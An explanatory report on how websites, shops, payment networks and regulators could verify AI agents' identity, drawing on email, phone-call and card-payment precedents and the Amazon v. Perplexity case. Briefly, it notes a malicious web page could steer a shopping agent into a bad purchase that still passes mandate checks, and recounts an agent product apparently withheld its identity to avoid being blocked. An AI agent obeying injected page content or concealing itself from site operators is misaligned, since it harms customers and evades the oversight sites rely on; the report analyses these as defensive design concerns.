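*Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) examined ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on a public blockchain, and found that an entry proves only that someone created an identity. It doesn't show that the agent has a separate operator or does anything. The standard also lets people leave feedback about agents, but only 21,872 addresses had left any, 7% of the number that had registered agents. The paper warns that feedback controlled by a few dozen addresses is no more useful than no feedback. A shop that checked only whether an agent had reviews wouldn't notice that so few addresses controlled them.

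Other proposals would record what agents do. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) covers both identities and later audits of agents' operations, and *Right to History* (2026) applies the hash tree to actions recorded by the operating system. Under the framework in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), each organisation signs a record of its own agents' actions and adds it to a shared log. The signature commits the organisation to its account but doesn't prove that the action took place.

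These logs also have trouble ensuring that nothing is missing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that can detect changes to recorded events but expressly doesn't guarantee that every event gets recorded. Certificate logs are nearly complete because browsers refuse certificates that lack a log's promise to record them. To get the same result with agents, the shop would have to refuse any order without a receipt from a log, and it would lose honest customers at first.

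Reading an action log is harder, too. A stranger could see that something was wrong with Fina's certificates, because they named a made-up company beside Cloudflare's well-known address. But a stranger who read that an agent had ordered forty pairs of headphones couldn't tell whether the customer had asked for forty or for one. Only the customer, the shop and perhaps an insurer or a court could judge that, and most of them would look only after something had gone wrong. For that they need a record that neither side can alter or deny, but it doesn't have to be public. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a log designed so that nobody can later deny that a record existed.

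### What a public log gives away

Certificate logs publish the name of every site that gets a certificate from a publicly trusted authority. If the shop obtains one for merger.shop.example, competitors can learn of the merger, and attackers can look for test servers the owner thought were hidden. The shop can hide the individual names by getting a certificate for *.shop.example instead, but it must then protect one key that works for all of them.

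Google considered ways to hide names and rejected them, because a dishonest authority could use the same feature to conceal a false certificate. It also argued that most of the information was already public, since researchers scan the web and collect the certificates that sites present.

That argument doesn't extend to agents' actions, because nobody can scan the web to learn what a person's agent bought or which clinic it contacted. *Agent Flight Recorder* therefore encrypts the contents of each entry by default and allows single events to be disclosed. Outsiders can still verify that nobody has changed the log, but they can't read it, so they couldn't notice a suspicious entry as they did with Fina's certificates. A log of company keys avoids most of this difficulty, because a company that signs its agents' requests has to publish its keys anyway.

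## Do laws and liability rules produce checking?

Laws have produced a lot of signing but much less enforcement by receivers. Most bind the signer, and some that require the receiver to check a signature let it ignore the result. Unlike Google and the browser makers, a government can place a duty directly on the receiver and decide who pays when a forgery gets through.

| Rule | Duty on the signer | Duty on the receiver | Must the receiver act on the result? |
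|---|---|---|---|
| US directive BOD 18-01 (2017) | Publish a DMARC policy of "reject" | None | No |
| US call-signing rules under the TRACED Act (2019) | Sign calls | Verify signed calls | Not on the signature alone |
| US card networks' liability shift (2015) | Issue chip cards or risk the loss | Read chips or risk the loss | No, but it may pay for the fraud |
| EU rule on qualified website certificates (2024) | Meet EU requirements | Browsers must recognise them and show the owner's name | Browsers must accept, with exceptions |
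| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Mark AI-made content | None | No |
| California's SB 942 and AB 853 | Mark AI-made content | Large platforms must look for provenance records | They must show users what they find |
| China's labelling measures (2025) | Mark AI-made content | Platforms must look for the mark | They must label the post |

### A federal order to senders

In October 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian federal agencies to stop others from forging their email. The order, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes as *BOD 18-01*, gave agencies 90 days to publish SPF and DMARC records with an address for reports. Within a year, for every domain, they had to ask receivers to reject mail that failed these checks. Agencies reported their progress every 30 days, and DHS scanned their systems to verify it.

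The email security firm Agari counted the results. Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018) gives the first and last figures below, and eWeek's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies* (2018) gives those in between.

| Date | Federal domains with a DMARC record | Federal domains asking for rejection |
|---|---|---|
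| October 2017 | about 18% | under 10% |
| December 2017 | 47% | no figure |
| January 2018 | no figure | 15% |
| July 2018 | 81% | 52% |
| October 15, 2018 | 85% | 74% |

In July 2018, only 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, had a DMARC policy of "reject". Patrick Peterson of Agari told eWeek that publishing a policy of "none" takes five minutes and that the hard part is moving on to "reject". The directive required agencies to make that move by a fixed date, but Google's rule for bulk senders did not.

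SecurityWeek (2018) reported that many agencies missed the deadline. Valimail, another email security firm, later found DMARC records at 79% of federal agencies, and 93% of those enforced them, according to MeriTalk. This means about 73% of agencies enforced DMARC, almost the same share as at the deadline. The two firms counted differently, but the similarity suggests that progress slowed after the deadline. Valimail credited the directive's clear wording, its specific guidance and the tools that let agencies check their own status. The General Services Administration also tested agencies and published the results on a dashboard, according to *Department of the Interior Generally Complied with Email and Web Security Mandates*, an inspection report by the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General.

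Other governments have used milder methods. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a British programme that gives public bodies free monitoring of their email records, and a Dutch rule requiring central government projects to adopt listed standards or publicly explain why not. Chile offers only voluntary advice, and 84% of its 915 designated vital operators had faults in their email authentication. The paper reports near-universal adoption in the countries with mandates, but it uses the same percentages for DMARC adoption in one place and for published security contacts in another, so those figures deserve little weight.

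BOD 18-01 did not require agencies to check the mail they received. CISA's guidance calls such checks "strongly recommended, but not explicitly required". The order could still protect the public because Gmail and other large receivers already checked DMARC and mostly obeyed a policy of "reject". The directive also made agencies use HTTPS and HSTS, and HSTS removes the visitor's option to click through a certificate warning. For both mail and the web, the government told agencies to publish instructions that other people's software would enforce.

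### Signed phone calls

American law went further with phone calls by requiring the receiving company to check. The TRACED Act of 2019 led the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, to require STIR/SHAKEN, a signing system meant to stop callers from displaying a false number.

Suppose the headphones shop phones a customer. The shop's phone company signs a small record containing the shop's number and a grade, and sends it along with the call. The customer's phone company fetches the matching public key and verifies the signature. FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal to tighten the rules, describes the three grades:

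| Grade | What the signing company vouches for |
|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to the number |
| B | It knows the customer but hasn't confirmed the right to the number |
| C | It cannot vouch for the caller, for example because the call came from abroad |

The receiving company must verify calls that arrive signed, but the rules don't require it to refuse a call whose signature fails. An unsigned call has no signature to verify. Phone companies instead use the grades in the software that decides which calls to block or label as likely spam. Signatures travel only over networks that use internet technology, so a call that passes through older equipment can lose its signature.

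Large phone companies had to sign calls by mid-2021. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls received by hundreds of phone companies using TransNexus software arrived signed, the highest share since the firm began publishing figures in April 2021. TNS (2026), which analyses calls for more than 150 companies, found that the seven largest US phone companies signed about 85% of the traffic they exchanged with others, while the rest signed around 20%. The TNS report, as quoted by The Record, attributes this gap to the cost of moving smaller companies to internet technology.

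Signing has had no obvious effect on the number of robocalls (automated calls). The counts below come from the call-blocking company YouMail, as reported by the consumer law group NCLC (2022), Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* and ConsumerAffairs (2026).

| Period | Robocalls in the United States |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 47.8 billion |
| 2019 | 58.5 billion |
| 2020 | 45.9 billion |
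| 2021 | 50.5 billion |
| 2024 | 52.8 billion |
| 2025 | 52.5 billion |
| 12 months to July 2026 | 48.7 billion |

Robocall volume fell most steeply in 2020, before the signing deadline. The latest 12-month total was the lowest since September 2022, but monthly volume had risen by more than 15% since October 2025. These totals are an imprecise measure of the law's effect because they include lawful calls such as appointment reminders. YouMail classed 37% of the 2018 calls as scams. In Compliance's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* describes the 906,622 complaints that the FCC received from 2020 to 2024 as a significant decrease, which suggests some improvement. There was no comparison group without the law, so neither the call totals nor the complaints isolate its effect.

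Many phone companies also sign calls with grades the calls don't qualify for. In filings that the FCC cites, one company reported that 48% of illegal calls carried an A. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 calls that displayed a false number and played an AI-made imitation of President Joe Biden's voice.

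The grades still carry some information. In TransNexus's data, 1.6% of A-grade calls were robocalls, compared with 7.8% of C-grade calls. But there were about four times as many A-grade calls as C-grade ones, so by these figures A-grade calls accounted for roughly 39% of graded robocalls. A phone company that trusted every A would let most of those robocalls through.

Incentives explain much of this. A company that carries calls earns money from volume and has no relationship with its customers' victims. Numeracle, a firm that verifies callers' identities, told the FCC that this is a basic conflict of interest. The penalty for false grades has also been weak. Phone companies need a token from an industry body, the STI Governance Authority, to get a signing certificate. According to the FCC, the body had never permanently revoked a token on its own initiative except over unpaid fees or missing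 revenue data. STI-GA (2026), the body's report on 2025, attributes that year's many removals and additions of authorised companies to FCC enforcement and other orders.

In May 2026 the FCC proposed putting more of the burden on companies further along a call's path, each of which would have to vet the company that hands it calls and take effective measures to stop illegal ones. The FCC considers this practical because about 10,900 phone companies had registered with it, compared with 471 million retail phone connections, and because a small number of companies are responsible for most of the illegal calls. An analysis by the conference-call company ZipDX traced 80% of illegal calls to 25 companies. The law already requires phone companies to refuse calls from any company missing from the FCC's register, but that refusal is based on a list rather than a signature.

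The same proposal would prohibit companies from accepting unsigned calls over internet connections. Because calls from older equipment that can't carry a signature would need separate treatment, companies would have to ask their suppliers what technology they use. An earlier proposal, the FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Robocalls* (2025), would require the receiving company to pass on verified information about the caller's identity to the customer.

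### Making the unprepared party pay

The US card networks got shops to check cards without ordering them to. A magnetic stripe's data never changes, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, which the issuing bank can verify. Before October 2015, the issuing bank usually bore the loss when a counterfeit card was used in a shop. After that, the loss fell on whichever side had not adopted chips, so a shop that could only swipe a chip card was liable if it was counterfeited.

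Visa reported that by December 2018 about two thirds of US storefronts accepted chip cards, and that counterfeit fraud at the shops that had switched had fallen by about three quarters since September 2015. The fall in fraud mainly shows that chips work. Adoption is better evidence of the liability rule's effect, although banks were issuing chip cards at the same time and some shops would have switched anyway.

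The rule put pressure on both sides at once, so neither could safely wait for the other. Visa had also announced it four years in advance, and the networks gave petrol stations, whose pumps were expensive to replace, until 2021. But the rule covered only cards used in person. A chip doesn't help an online shop that receives only a card number, and online card fraud kept growing.

### Browsers that must accept a certificate

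The EU has done the opposite of the FCC by telling a relying party what it must accept. A 2024 amendment to its digital identity law requires browsers to recognise qualified website certificates, which come from authorities that EU governments supervise, and to show users the verified name of the site's owner. New and small browser makers are exempt.

Browser makers objected because they decide for themselves which certificate authorities to trust, and removing one is their main remedy after a failure like DigiNotar's. Hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter in November 2023 warning that a government could use an authority it controlled to intercept its citizens' traffic. The EU argued that people should be able to see who runs a website. The final text lets a browser take precautions against a certificate when there are well-founded security concerns, but the browser maker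 has to notify the public authorities.

Chrome's 2019 experiment gives a reason to doubt that benefit, since hiding the company name barely changed what people did. The rule could help software more, because an agent could compare the verified owner's name with the company it meant to pay.

### What the rules for AI require

The EU AI Act mostly places its transparency duties on those who make and use AI systems. Article 50 requires makers of AI generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form, and it took effect in August 2026, according to Otsuka and colleagues. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, included extra time for generators already on the market. The EU's AI Office has been drafting a code of practice on marking content.

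None of this requires a social platform to read the marks. The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to reduce certain risks to society, but it lists clear marking of deepfakes as only one way to do so, so platforms can choose other measures.

California's SB 942 similarly began by requiring large AI providers to mark content and offer a free detection tool. AB 853, signed in October 2025, added duties for the platforms that receive the content. From January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data in the files people post, let users see it, and, where technically feasible, avoid knowingly removing it. These rules target the failures that researchers found when they uploaded marked files. But the duty applies only when a file contains provenance data, so posting a screenshot avoids it.

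China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, deal with that case more directly. A platform must check a file's metadata for the mark and label the post if it finds one. If it finds no mark but detects other traces of AI, it must label the post as suspected AI content. This catches some unmarked AI content but also mislabels more human work.

These laws concern the origin of content rather than the identity of agents. An April 2026 survey by Otsuka and colleagues of the EU, the United States, China, Japan and Singapore lists no binding rule that a website must check who operates an agent. Singapore comes closest, with October 2025 guidance from its cybersecurity agency that calls on organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents and authenticate them with short-lived credentials. The survey covers only five jurisdictions, so a narrower duty may exist elsewhere. Existing laws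 can also have an indirect effect. For example, EU payment law makes banks authenticate the payer for most online payments, whether a person or an agent fills in the order.

The United States has no federal law on AI identity. In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents, which covers authentication, limits on access, records that nobody can later deny, and defences against prompt injection. That month, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to develop standards that let different systems work together. Neither is binding, but they may still matter because a regulator that wants to require a check needs a standard to cite, as DHS did with DMARC.

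### Does signing have to come first?

One view is that duties on signers produce only formal compliance. The phone system supports this view, since phone companies met their duty to sign by giving an A rating to calls they knew little about. Other examples are the most common DMARC record, which contains no request for receivers to act, and marks on AI pictures that platforms read inconsistently and then remove.

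The opposing view, that most honest senders must sign before anyone can refuse those who don't, is also partly right. Based on TransNexus's average, a phone company that refused every unsigned call in August 2026 would have turned away about 45% of its calls. The share would have been higher in 2021, and many of the refused calls would have been legitimate.

The federal email directive shows that a duty on signers alone can work. It had two advantages over the phone rules. Large receivers were already checking DMARC, so an agency's policy took effect as soon as it was published. An agency that signs its mail also protects its own name, so it has little reason to sign a fraudster's message, whereas a phone company signs for paying customers and a false grade harms somebody else.

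OpenAI signs requests from its own agent and would damage its own reputation by misusing the signature. A cloud service that signs for the agents of many businesses, as Amazon's does, is closer to the phone company's position. A law that required agents to sign would therefore need stricter oversight of companies that sign for others, including a body willing to withdraw their right to sign.

Neither view justifies exempting receivers indefinitely. Small phone companies can keep sending unsigned calls because others keep accepting them, and five years of waiting left their share near 20%. The card networks avoided this by announcing in advance when liability for losses would shift. A government could do the same by requiring signatures and, at the same time, setting a later date from which receivers must limit unsigned requests. The date would have to allow for senders that cannot sign, as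 the FCC's proposal does for calls from older equipment.

### Who pays when someone impersonates an agent?

Suppose an impostor orders headphones under the name of a well-known agent and pays with a stolen card number. The shop usually bears the loss, because the cardholder disputes the charge and the card networks' rules generally favour the cardholder when nobody presented the card in person. The shop therefore has a good reason to check the payment but less reason to check the agent, because a thief could just as easily give the stolen number to a genuine agent with a valid signature.

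Agent identity matters more when a shop relies on it in place of other evidence, for instance by letting a recognised agent spend from a customer's saved account. If the agent was an impostor, the customer will deny the order, and the shop will look for someone else to pay. Under ordinary agency law, the company the impostor claimed to represent is unlikely to be responsible, because it did nothing to make the claim believable. The case is harder if the impostor signed with the company's stolen key. The company published the matching public key and invited sites to rely on it, so a shop that had verified the signature could argue that the company should bear the loss.

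Otsuka and colleagues write that no jurisdiction has a liability framework made for autonomous agents. They add that the EU AI Act sorts systems by risk but doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its delegated authority. Until courts decide such cases, a shop can't be sure that verifying a signature would improve its legal position.

*How to Count AIs* proposes registered companies for AI agents, whose every action would have to carry the company's digital certificate. An action without the certificate would not legally count as the company's. A shop that shipped headphones on an uncertified order would have no contract and nobody to bill, so it would check before shipping. The company could also suffer losses if the wrong AI got hold of its certificate, and the authors expect this risk to make whoever runs the company careful about sharing access.

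Like the card rule, this puts the loss on the side that failed to take its precaution. But it would reach only agents that act through such companies. The authors expect too few people to set up these companies voluntarily, so they consider legal mandates.

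## Who could insist on checks for AI agents, and at what cost?

Few if any laws make websites check who operates an agent, so the pressure to check would have to come from companies, as it did when Google pushed websites towards HTTPS and bulk senders towards DMARC. Content delivery networks are best placed to apply that pressure when an agent browses, and card networks when it pays. Both have built ways to check agents but leave most decisions to site owners. Identifying an agent also makes it easier for sites to refuse it, a problem that led to Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity.

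### What Chrome and Gmail had in common

Chrome and Gmail could enforce their own rules because Chrome opens the page and Gmail receives the message. Each reached so many people that websites and newsletters couldn't risk losing them. Both could also change defaults for users who never look at their settings. They raised penalties in steps, Chrome from a label to a prompt and Gmail from delaying mail to rejecting it, which gave site owners and senders time to fix mistakes.

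Five kinds of company could try the same with AI agents.

| Candidate | What passes through its hands | Few enough to matter? | Can it set defaults for others? | Can it raise penalties in steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content delivery networks and firewalls | Requests to the sites they serve | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a delay to a block |
| Card networks | Card payments, but not browsing | Yes | Yes, through their contracts | Yes, by moving losses on a set date |
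| Agent developers | Their own agents' requests | No | Only for their own agents | Not against websites |
| Makers of operating systems and app stores | Software on phones and computers, but not agents in the cloud | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large marketplaces | Visits to their own sites | Yes | Only on their own sites | Yes |

Content delivery networks come closest to Chrome's position, and two of them, Cloudflare and Akamai, already account for most of the refusals that Chen and colleagues measured. But a Chrome user can switch browsers if Chrome blocks too much. A person whose agent is refused by Cloudflare or Akamai can't switch networks, because the network's customer is the website.

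Agent developers have little leverage over websites. They have more when an agent connects to a tool or another agent, because they can make the visiting agent refuse an unsigned agent card, much as Chrome refuses a bad certificate.

Operating system makers could give agents on customers' own computers a safe place for a signing key. Phones and many computers now contain protected hardware that can sign with a key the owner can't copy. Apple or Google could use this hardware to vouch that an unmodified app sent a request. They would then decide which agents can prove who they are, and Google runs agents of its own. Anyone who runs modified or home-built software would probably fail the check.

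### What the intermediaries ship

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced the default most favourable to signing. In November 2025 it added Web Bot Auth to its web firewall and began automatically letting through agents with valid signatures (AWS, 2025). The firewall had a rule that blocked AI bots that AWS had not verified. Site owners who use that rule now admit signed agents without changing anything, so an agent company gains access to their sites by signing.

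According to *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* (Chokshi, 2025), Akamai's servers fetch the operator's keys, validate the signature and classify the request as coming from a validated bot. Each Akamai customer then decides whether to allow, challenge, delay or block that traffic.

Until July 2026, Cloudflare allowed every bot it had verified by default. Lee and Becker write in *Your site, your rules* that Cloudflare now sorts AI traffic by purpose: search crawlers build an index, agents act for a person in real time, and training crawlers collect data for models. Customers on every plan can set a separate rule for each purpose. The options, listed in Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*, are to block on all pages, block only on pages with ads, or allow. A site that blocks agents also blocks verified agents, including those with valid signatures.

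Cloudflare had planned to block agents and training crawlers by default on new sites' pages with ads from September 15, 2026. Search Engine Journal reported that existing free customers who had never changed their settings would move to the same defaults. But according to BlazeCommerce's *What changed in Cloudflare on September 15, 2026*, Cloudflare dropped the new blocking defaults on September 15 and moved existing sites to a setting that refuses training crawlers such as GPTBot but lets Googlebot keep crawling for search.

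Lee and Becker defended the original plan by pointing out that a page with ads is meant for people. The earlier condition for when a site gains by refusing unproved requests assumed that every honest request is worth something to the site, but if the site relies on advertising, V can be zero or less for an agent that reads the page and shows no ads to anyone. The site then does best to refuse all agents, forged or genuine, and a signature only helps it identify them. A headphones shop differs because an agent may place an order.

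Publishers also object that some companies' crawlers request many pages but send back few visitors, which identity checks don't address. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) cites Cloudflare counts showing that in July 2026, Google's crawlers requested about five pages for each visitor Google sent back, while Anthropic's requested just under 2,000. These counts cover all kinds of crawlers, so they don't show what a shopping agent is worth to a shop.

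Lee and Becker also say that unverified bots are still blocked by default. That can't be true of most sites, since sites behind Cloudflare hardly ever refused the unknown research bot in Chen and colleagues' test. The default probably applies only where a customer has turned on bot protection.

### What a shop checks when an agent pays

Card networks are involved at checkout, where the shop needs to know whether the customer agreed to the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, both address this. The two companies have contributed the specifications to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for its sign-in standards. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, has explained how they fit together.

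Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy one pair of headphones for under $100, then goes to bed. Under AP2, the agent carries two signed records called mandates. The checkout mandate describes what she wants to buy, and the payment mandate describes how she wants to pay, including her budget and the cards the agent may use. Both begin as "open", meaning they state her limits without naming a particular order.

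The agent then finds a pair for $80 and the shop finalises the cart. The mandates become "closed" and record an authorisation for that amount and that cart. The customer could authorise the closed mandates herself if she were awake, but she is asleep, so the agent does so within the limits she set.

Verifiable Intent supplies the proof by linking the customer to a cryptographic key, often one she unlocks on her own device, and recording what she allowed. It can also show the shop and the bank different parts of the record, so that each sees only what it needs.

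Kaushik explains the design and doesn't give shops a checklist, but a careful shop would have to establish five things before shipping:

1. The signatures on the mandates are valid, so nobody has altered them.
2. The key behind the open mandates belongs to the customer.
3. The closed checkout mandate matches the cart, including the model, the quantity and the price.
4. The cart stays within the limits in the open mandate.
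5. The closed payment mandate covers the same cart and amount, using a card she allowed.

If a faulty agent orders forty pairs of headphones, the order fails the fourth test even if the agent company's signature on the request is valid. But if a malicious web page gets the agent to buy a worthless $80 pair, the order can pass all five tests. The mandates prove only that the customer set certain limits and that the order respects them, not that she would have wanted those headphones.

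Kaushik expects signed evidence to make disputes easier to resolve but doesn't say who pays if a shop skips the tests. Unless a card network decides otherwise, the shop will generally bear the loss, as it does with other disputed online orders. Without the tests, the shop would have little evidence to contest the customer's claim, though running them wouldn't guarantee that it wins.

Card networks could offer that assurance, as they already do with 3-D Secure, the extra confirmation step in some online purchases. The customer's bank confirms who is buying and then usually bears the loss if the purchase was fraudulent. If the networks treated valid mandates the same way, shops would save money by checking them, and agent companies would have to supply them to compete. Announcing the date of the change years ahead, as the networks did for chip cards, would give both sides time to prepare.

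The networks can't do much about agents that only read pages. They may also miss an agent that shops through a customer's own account with her saved card, since the payment looks like any other purchase she makes there.

### Amazon and the undeclared shopping agent

Amazon faced this problem with Comet, a web browser from Perplexity that runs on the customer's computer and includes an optional AI assistant. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the shop. Amazon's servers communicate only with the customer's browser.

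Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* reports that Amazon warned Perplexity twice in September 2025 and formally demanded on October 31 that it stop. Amazon sued in November.

The judges centred the dispute on Perplexity's decision not to send a User-Agent string showing that a customer had activated the assistant, which Amazon could have used to block it. The companies also disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately altered the string after Amazon first identified and blocked the assistant. Whatever its motive, Perplexity could expect Amazon to refuse the assistant if it identified itself honestly.

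The lower court sided with Amazon in March 2026. It relied on an earlier case in which a company kept using Facebook on its users' behalf after Facebook told it to stop, and reasoned that a user's consent isn't enough once the website has expressly withdrawn permission. The appeals court paused the order about a week later (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and threw it out in August.

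The judges found that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. They also worried that if Amazon's argument were right, Perplexity's customers might be committing a crime by helping it break into Amazon's servers. They found only weak evidence that the assistant harmed Amazon. Amazon had argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method and that it created security risks, but its own expert's only example involving a shopping site didn't concern Amazon.

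Amazon asked for a rehearing in its case against Perplexity AI. In MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), a software industry association argues that the ruling creates deep uncertainty about when a company is responsible for what its agent does. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. According to MediaPost, the judges refused the rehearing on September 10, leaving the rest of the lawsuit to the lower court.

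The Ninth Circuit confined its ruling to this record and these two statutes, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. It also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon could use those terms to forbid undeclared agents, but it would have to detect them without Perplexity's help. The penalty would fall on the customer, whose account Amazon could restrict, rather than on Perplexity.

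A marketplace can therefore require agents to identify themselves and still not get identification, if agents expect to be refused as a result. Amazon also launched its own AI agents in 2025, which gives it a commercial reason to keep rivals out, and a valid signature would have made Comet easier to block from its shop. Amazon's cloud business has the opposite incentive, and a valid signature helps an agent get into a shop that uses AWS's firewall.

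### Private companies deciding who may browse

Browser makers also have great power, since they choose which certificate authorities to trust. But an ordinary certificate establishes only who controls a domain, and even a phishing site can get one. Cloudflare uses its power to check behavior as well as identity. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires operators seeking verified status to identify their bots reliably, by a signature, by published addresses with a stable User-Agent string, or by reverse DNS. The bots must also behave well, which includes obeying robots.txt and keeping their request rates reasonable.

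Cloudflare can withdraw trusted status if, for instance, an AI crawler ignores the delay a site asks for between requests, or an operator leaves security flaws unpatched. Lee and Becker call the loss of this status across more than 20% of web domains "a deterrent with teeth". Cloudflare also denies the status to bots that reproduce content in full. Some of these rules are sensible, but they combine proof of identity with one company's view of good conduct.

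According to an Agent Community article, an operator has to apply, satisfy Cloudflare's policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and Cloudflare removes inactive agents. If so, a new agent may fail to qualify merely because it is new. PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* reports that operators can now edit their entries. Automatic review should shorten the wait, but Cloudflare still writes the rules.

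Cloudflare also has money at stake. Its Pay Per Crawl service, still in a private trial, lets sites charge crawlers, and Cloudflare handles the payments. Chowdhury points out that Cloudflare both publishes the figures on how little traffic AI crawlers send back and sells the remedy.

Open registries would weaken this control. A registry lists agents and where to find their keys, and with a common format, any organisation could publish one for any site to use. A shop, for example, could combine a university's list of research crawlers with a trade association's list of shopping agents. Cloudflare published a registry format with Amazon's agent service, Bedrock AgentCore, in October 2025. But someone still has to decide who belongs on each list, and most sites would probably use whichever list their intermediary had chosen, just as few people change the certificate authorities their browser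 trusts.

Chowdhury proposes that sites do the checking themselves. Each site would publish a file called terms.txt, stating whether it allows, charges for or refuses visits to each part of the site for each purpose, and how it handles unsigned requests. An agent would sign its request and its declared purpose. The site would then check the signature and its own terms, collect any payment, and return the page with a signed receipt.

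In Chowdhury's tests, this check added between 0.20 and 0.65 milliseconds to each request on one virtual processor, or about three to eleven minutes of processor time per million requests. Small sites are held back by a lack of engineers and information, not computing power. Cloudflare sees how an agent behaves at many sites, whereas a single shop sees only its own visitors and has little basis for judging an unfamiliar operator.

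Chowdhury also acknowledges that a signed purpose shows who declared it but not whether it is true, and that a site can't force a dishonest scraper to sign.

### Small operators and people who want to stay anonymous

Web Bot Auth is cheap enough for one person to use, but it reduces her privacy. A signature from ChatGPT's agent reveals little about the person using it, because many people use the same agent. If she runs her own agent with its own key, the signature is unique to her. Every site she visits could recognise her, and an intermediary that serves many of those sites could connect the visits. Lee and Becker concede that Cloudflare's scheme may not work for people who need to avoid being identified.

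She could use a hosted service that signs for many customers. She could then rely on the service's name, but she would depend on the company to stay on good terms with the intermediaries, and the company would see what she does.

Anonymous credentials offer another answer. They let someone prove that a trusted organisation has vouched for her without revealing which of its members she is. One way to build them uses a blind signature, in which the organisation signs a token that it can't see. The organisation publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. The agent turns a random token into a number m, picks another random number r, and proceeds as follows, with every result reduced to its remainder after division by n:

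```
agent sends:        m × r^e
issuer returns:     (m × r^e)^d  =  m^d × r
agent divides by r: m^d
```

The result, m^d, is the organisation's valid signature on m. The last step works because the organisation chose d so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives back the same number. The organisation saw only the disguised number, so it can't recognise the token even if the site later shows it. It can limit each member to, say, a hundred tokens a day, and the site refuses tokens that have already been used. Lee and Becker suggest exploring private rate limiting for the same purpose.

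These credentials suit reading better than buying. A site can't tell which tokens came from the same member, so it can't build up a record of anyone's behaviour. If one member misbehaves, the site can only complain to the organisation that issued the token or refuse all of that organisation's tokens. The issuing organisation also becomes a gatekeeper, and members can sell tokens they don't need. Nobody can use an anonymous token to work out who should pay for a disputed order.

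Chowdhury suggests a compromise for people with subscriptions. The service where a subscriber signs in would give her agent a different pseudonym for each site, along with a list of what it may do there. A newspaper could then tell that the agent belongs to a subscriber without learning who she is, though the sign-in service would still know.

### Competing schemes

A shop that wants to verify agents can choose from several schemes. Besides Web Bot Auth, Chokshi lists Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, Mastercard's Agent Pay, and Skyfire's Know Your Agent, which ties each agent to a verified organisation or to the user behind it. Some check different things, as Web Bot Auth and AP2 do, so a shop might need more than one. Where they overlap, the shop or its supplier has to support each one, which raises the cost of checking.

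Even a single standard can develop incompatible versions. Chokshi's 2025 sample signature uses the web address of the key list as the key label, but the current Web Bot Auth draft requires a fingerprint of the key. A checker based on the sample could reject signatures that follow the draft.

Kaushik says a main reason for developing AP2 and Verifiable Intent in one organisation is to prevent such differences. The example of email suggests that the schemes don't all have to merge. SPF and DKIM remained separate, and DMARC accepts a match from either. An intermediary could likewise accept several agent schemes and give the shop a single result.

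### Verified agents that still misbehave

Verification tells the site whom to hold responsible if a genuine agent places a harmful order, but it doesn't prevent the order. Holding someone responsible works best when one company controls everything the agent does.

Cloudflare distinguishes "direct" bots, which one operator controls, from "intermediary" services that many people use. A shop may trust the company behind an intermediary service without trusting everyone who uses it. If the shop sees only the company's name and one user places fraudulent orders, the shop must either refuse all the company's users or accept the fraud.

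To get around this, Cloudflare is testing a system in which the service adds a line to each request naming the customer it acts for. The shop could then refuse one customer of the service and admit the rest. But the shop would have to trust the service to name its own paying customers honestly. American phone companies have the same conflict of interest when they grade their own customers' calls, and many give high grades to illegal calls. Cloudflare can punish a dishonest service by withdrawing its verified status, but that would also harm all of the service's honest customers.

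## How can one test whether a system really checks?

To test whether a shop verifies signatures, someone has to send it an order for headphones whose signature should fail and see whether the shop treats it differently from a genuine order. Sending only a genuine order isn't enough, because a shop that ignores signatures would ship it too.

A vendor's announcement can't replace that test. AWS's web firewall supports Web Bot Auth, but it runs the check only for customers who pay extra for its bot-control rules and use version 4.0 or later of them. Because AWS charges for each request those rules inspect, its customer guide, *Bot Management*, explains how to exclude parts of a site. One example inspects only requests to a search page. If a shop copied that example, its firewall would support Web Bot Auth but would not run the check on orders.

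Even when the check runs, the result may change nothing. The firewall labels each signed request as verified, invalid, expired or from an unknown bot. According to AWS's documentation, site owners can write their own rules for the last three labels. If they write none, an invalid signature does not by itself count against the request, though the firewall may still block it for another reason.

A published record shows even less, because it describes the sender and not what any receiver does. An agent company's list of keys shows that the company can sign, and a DMARC record shows what a domain's owner asks receivers to do.

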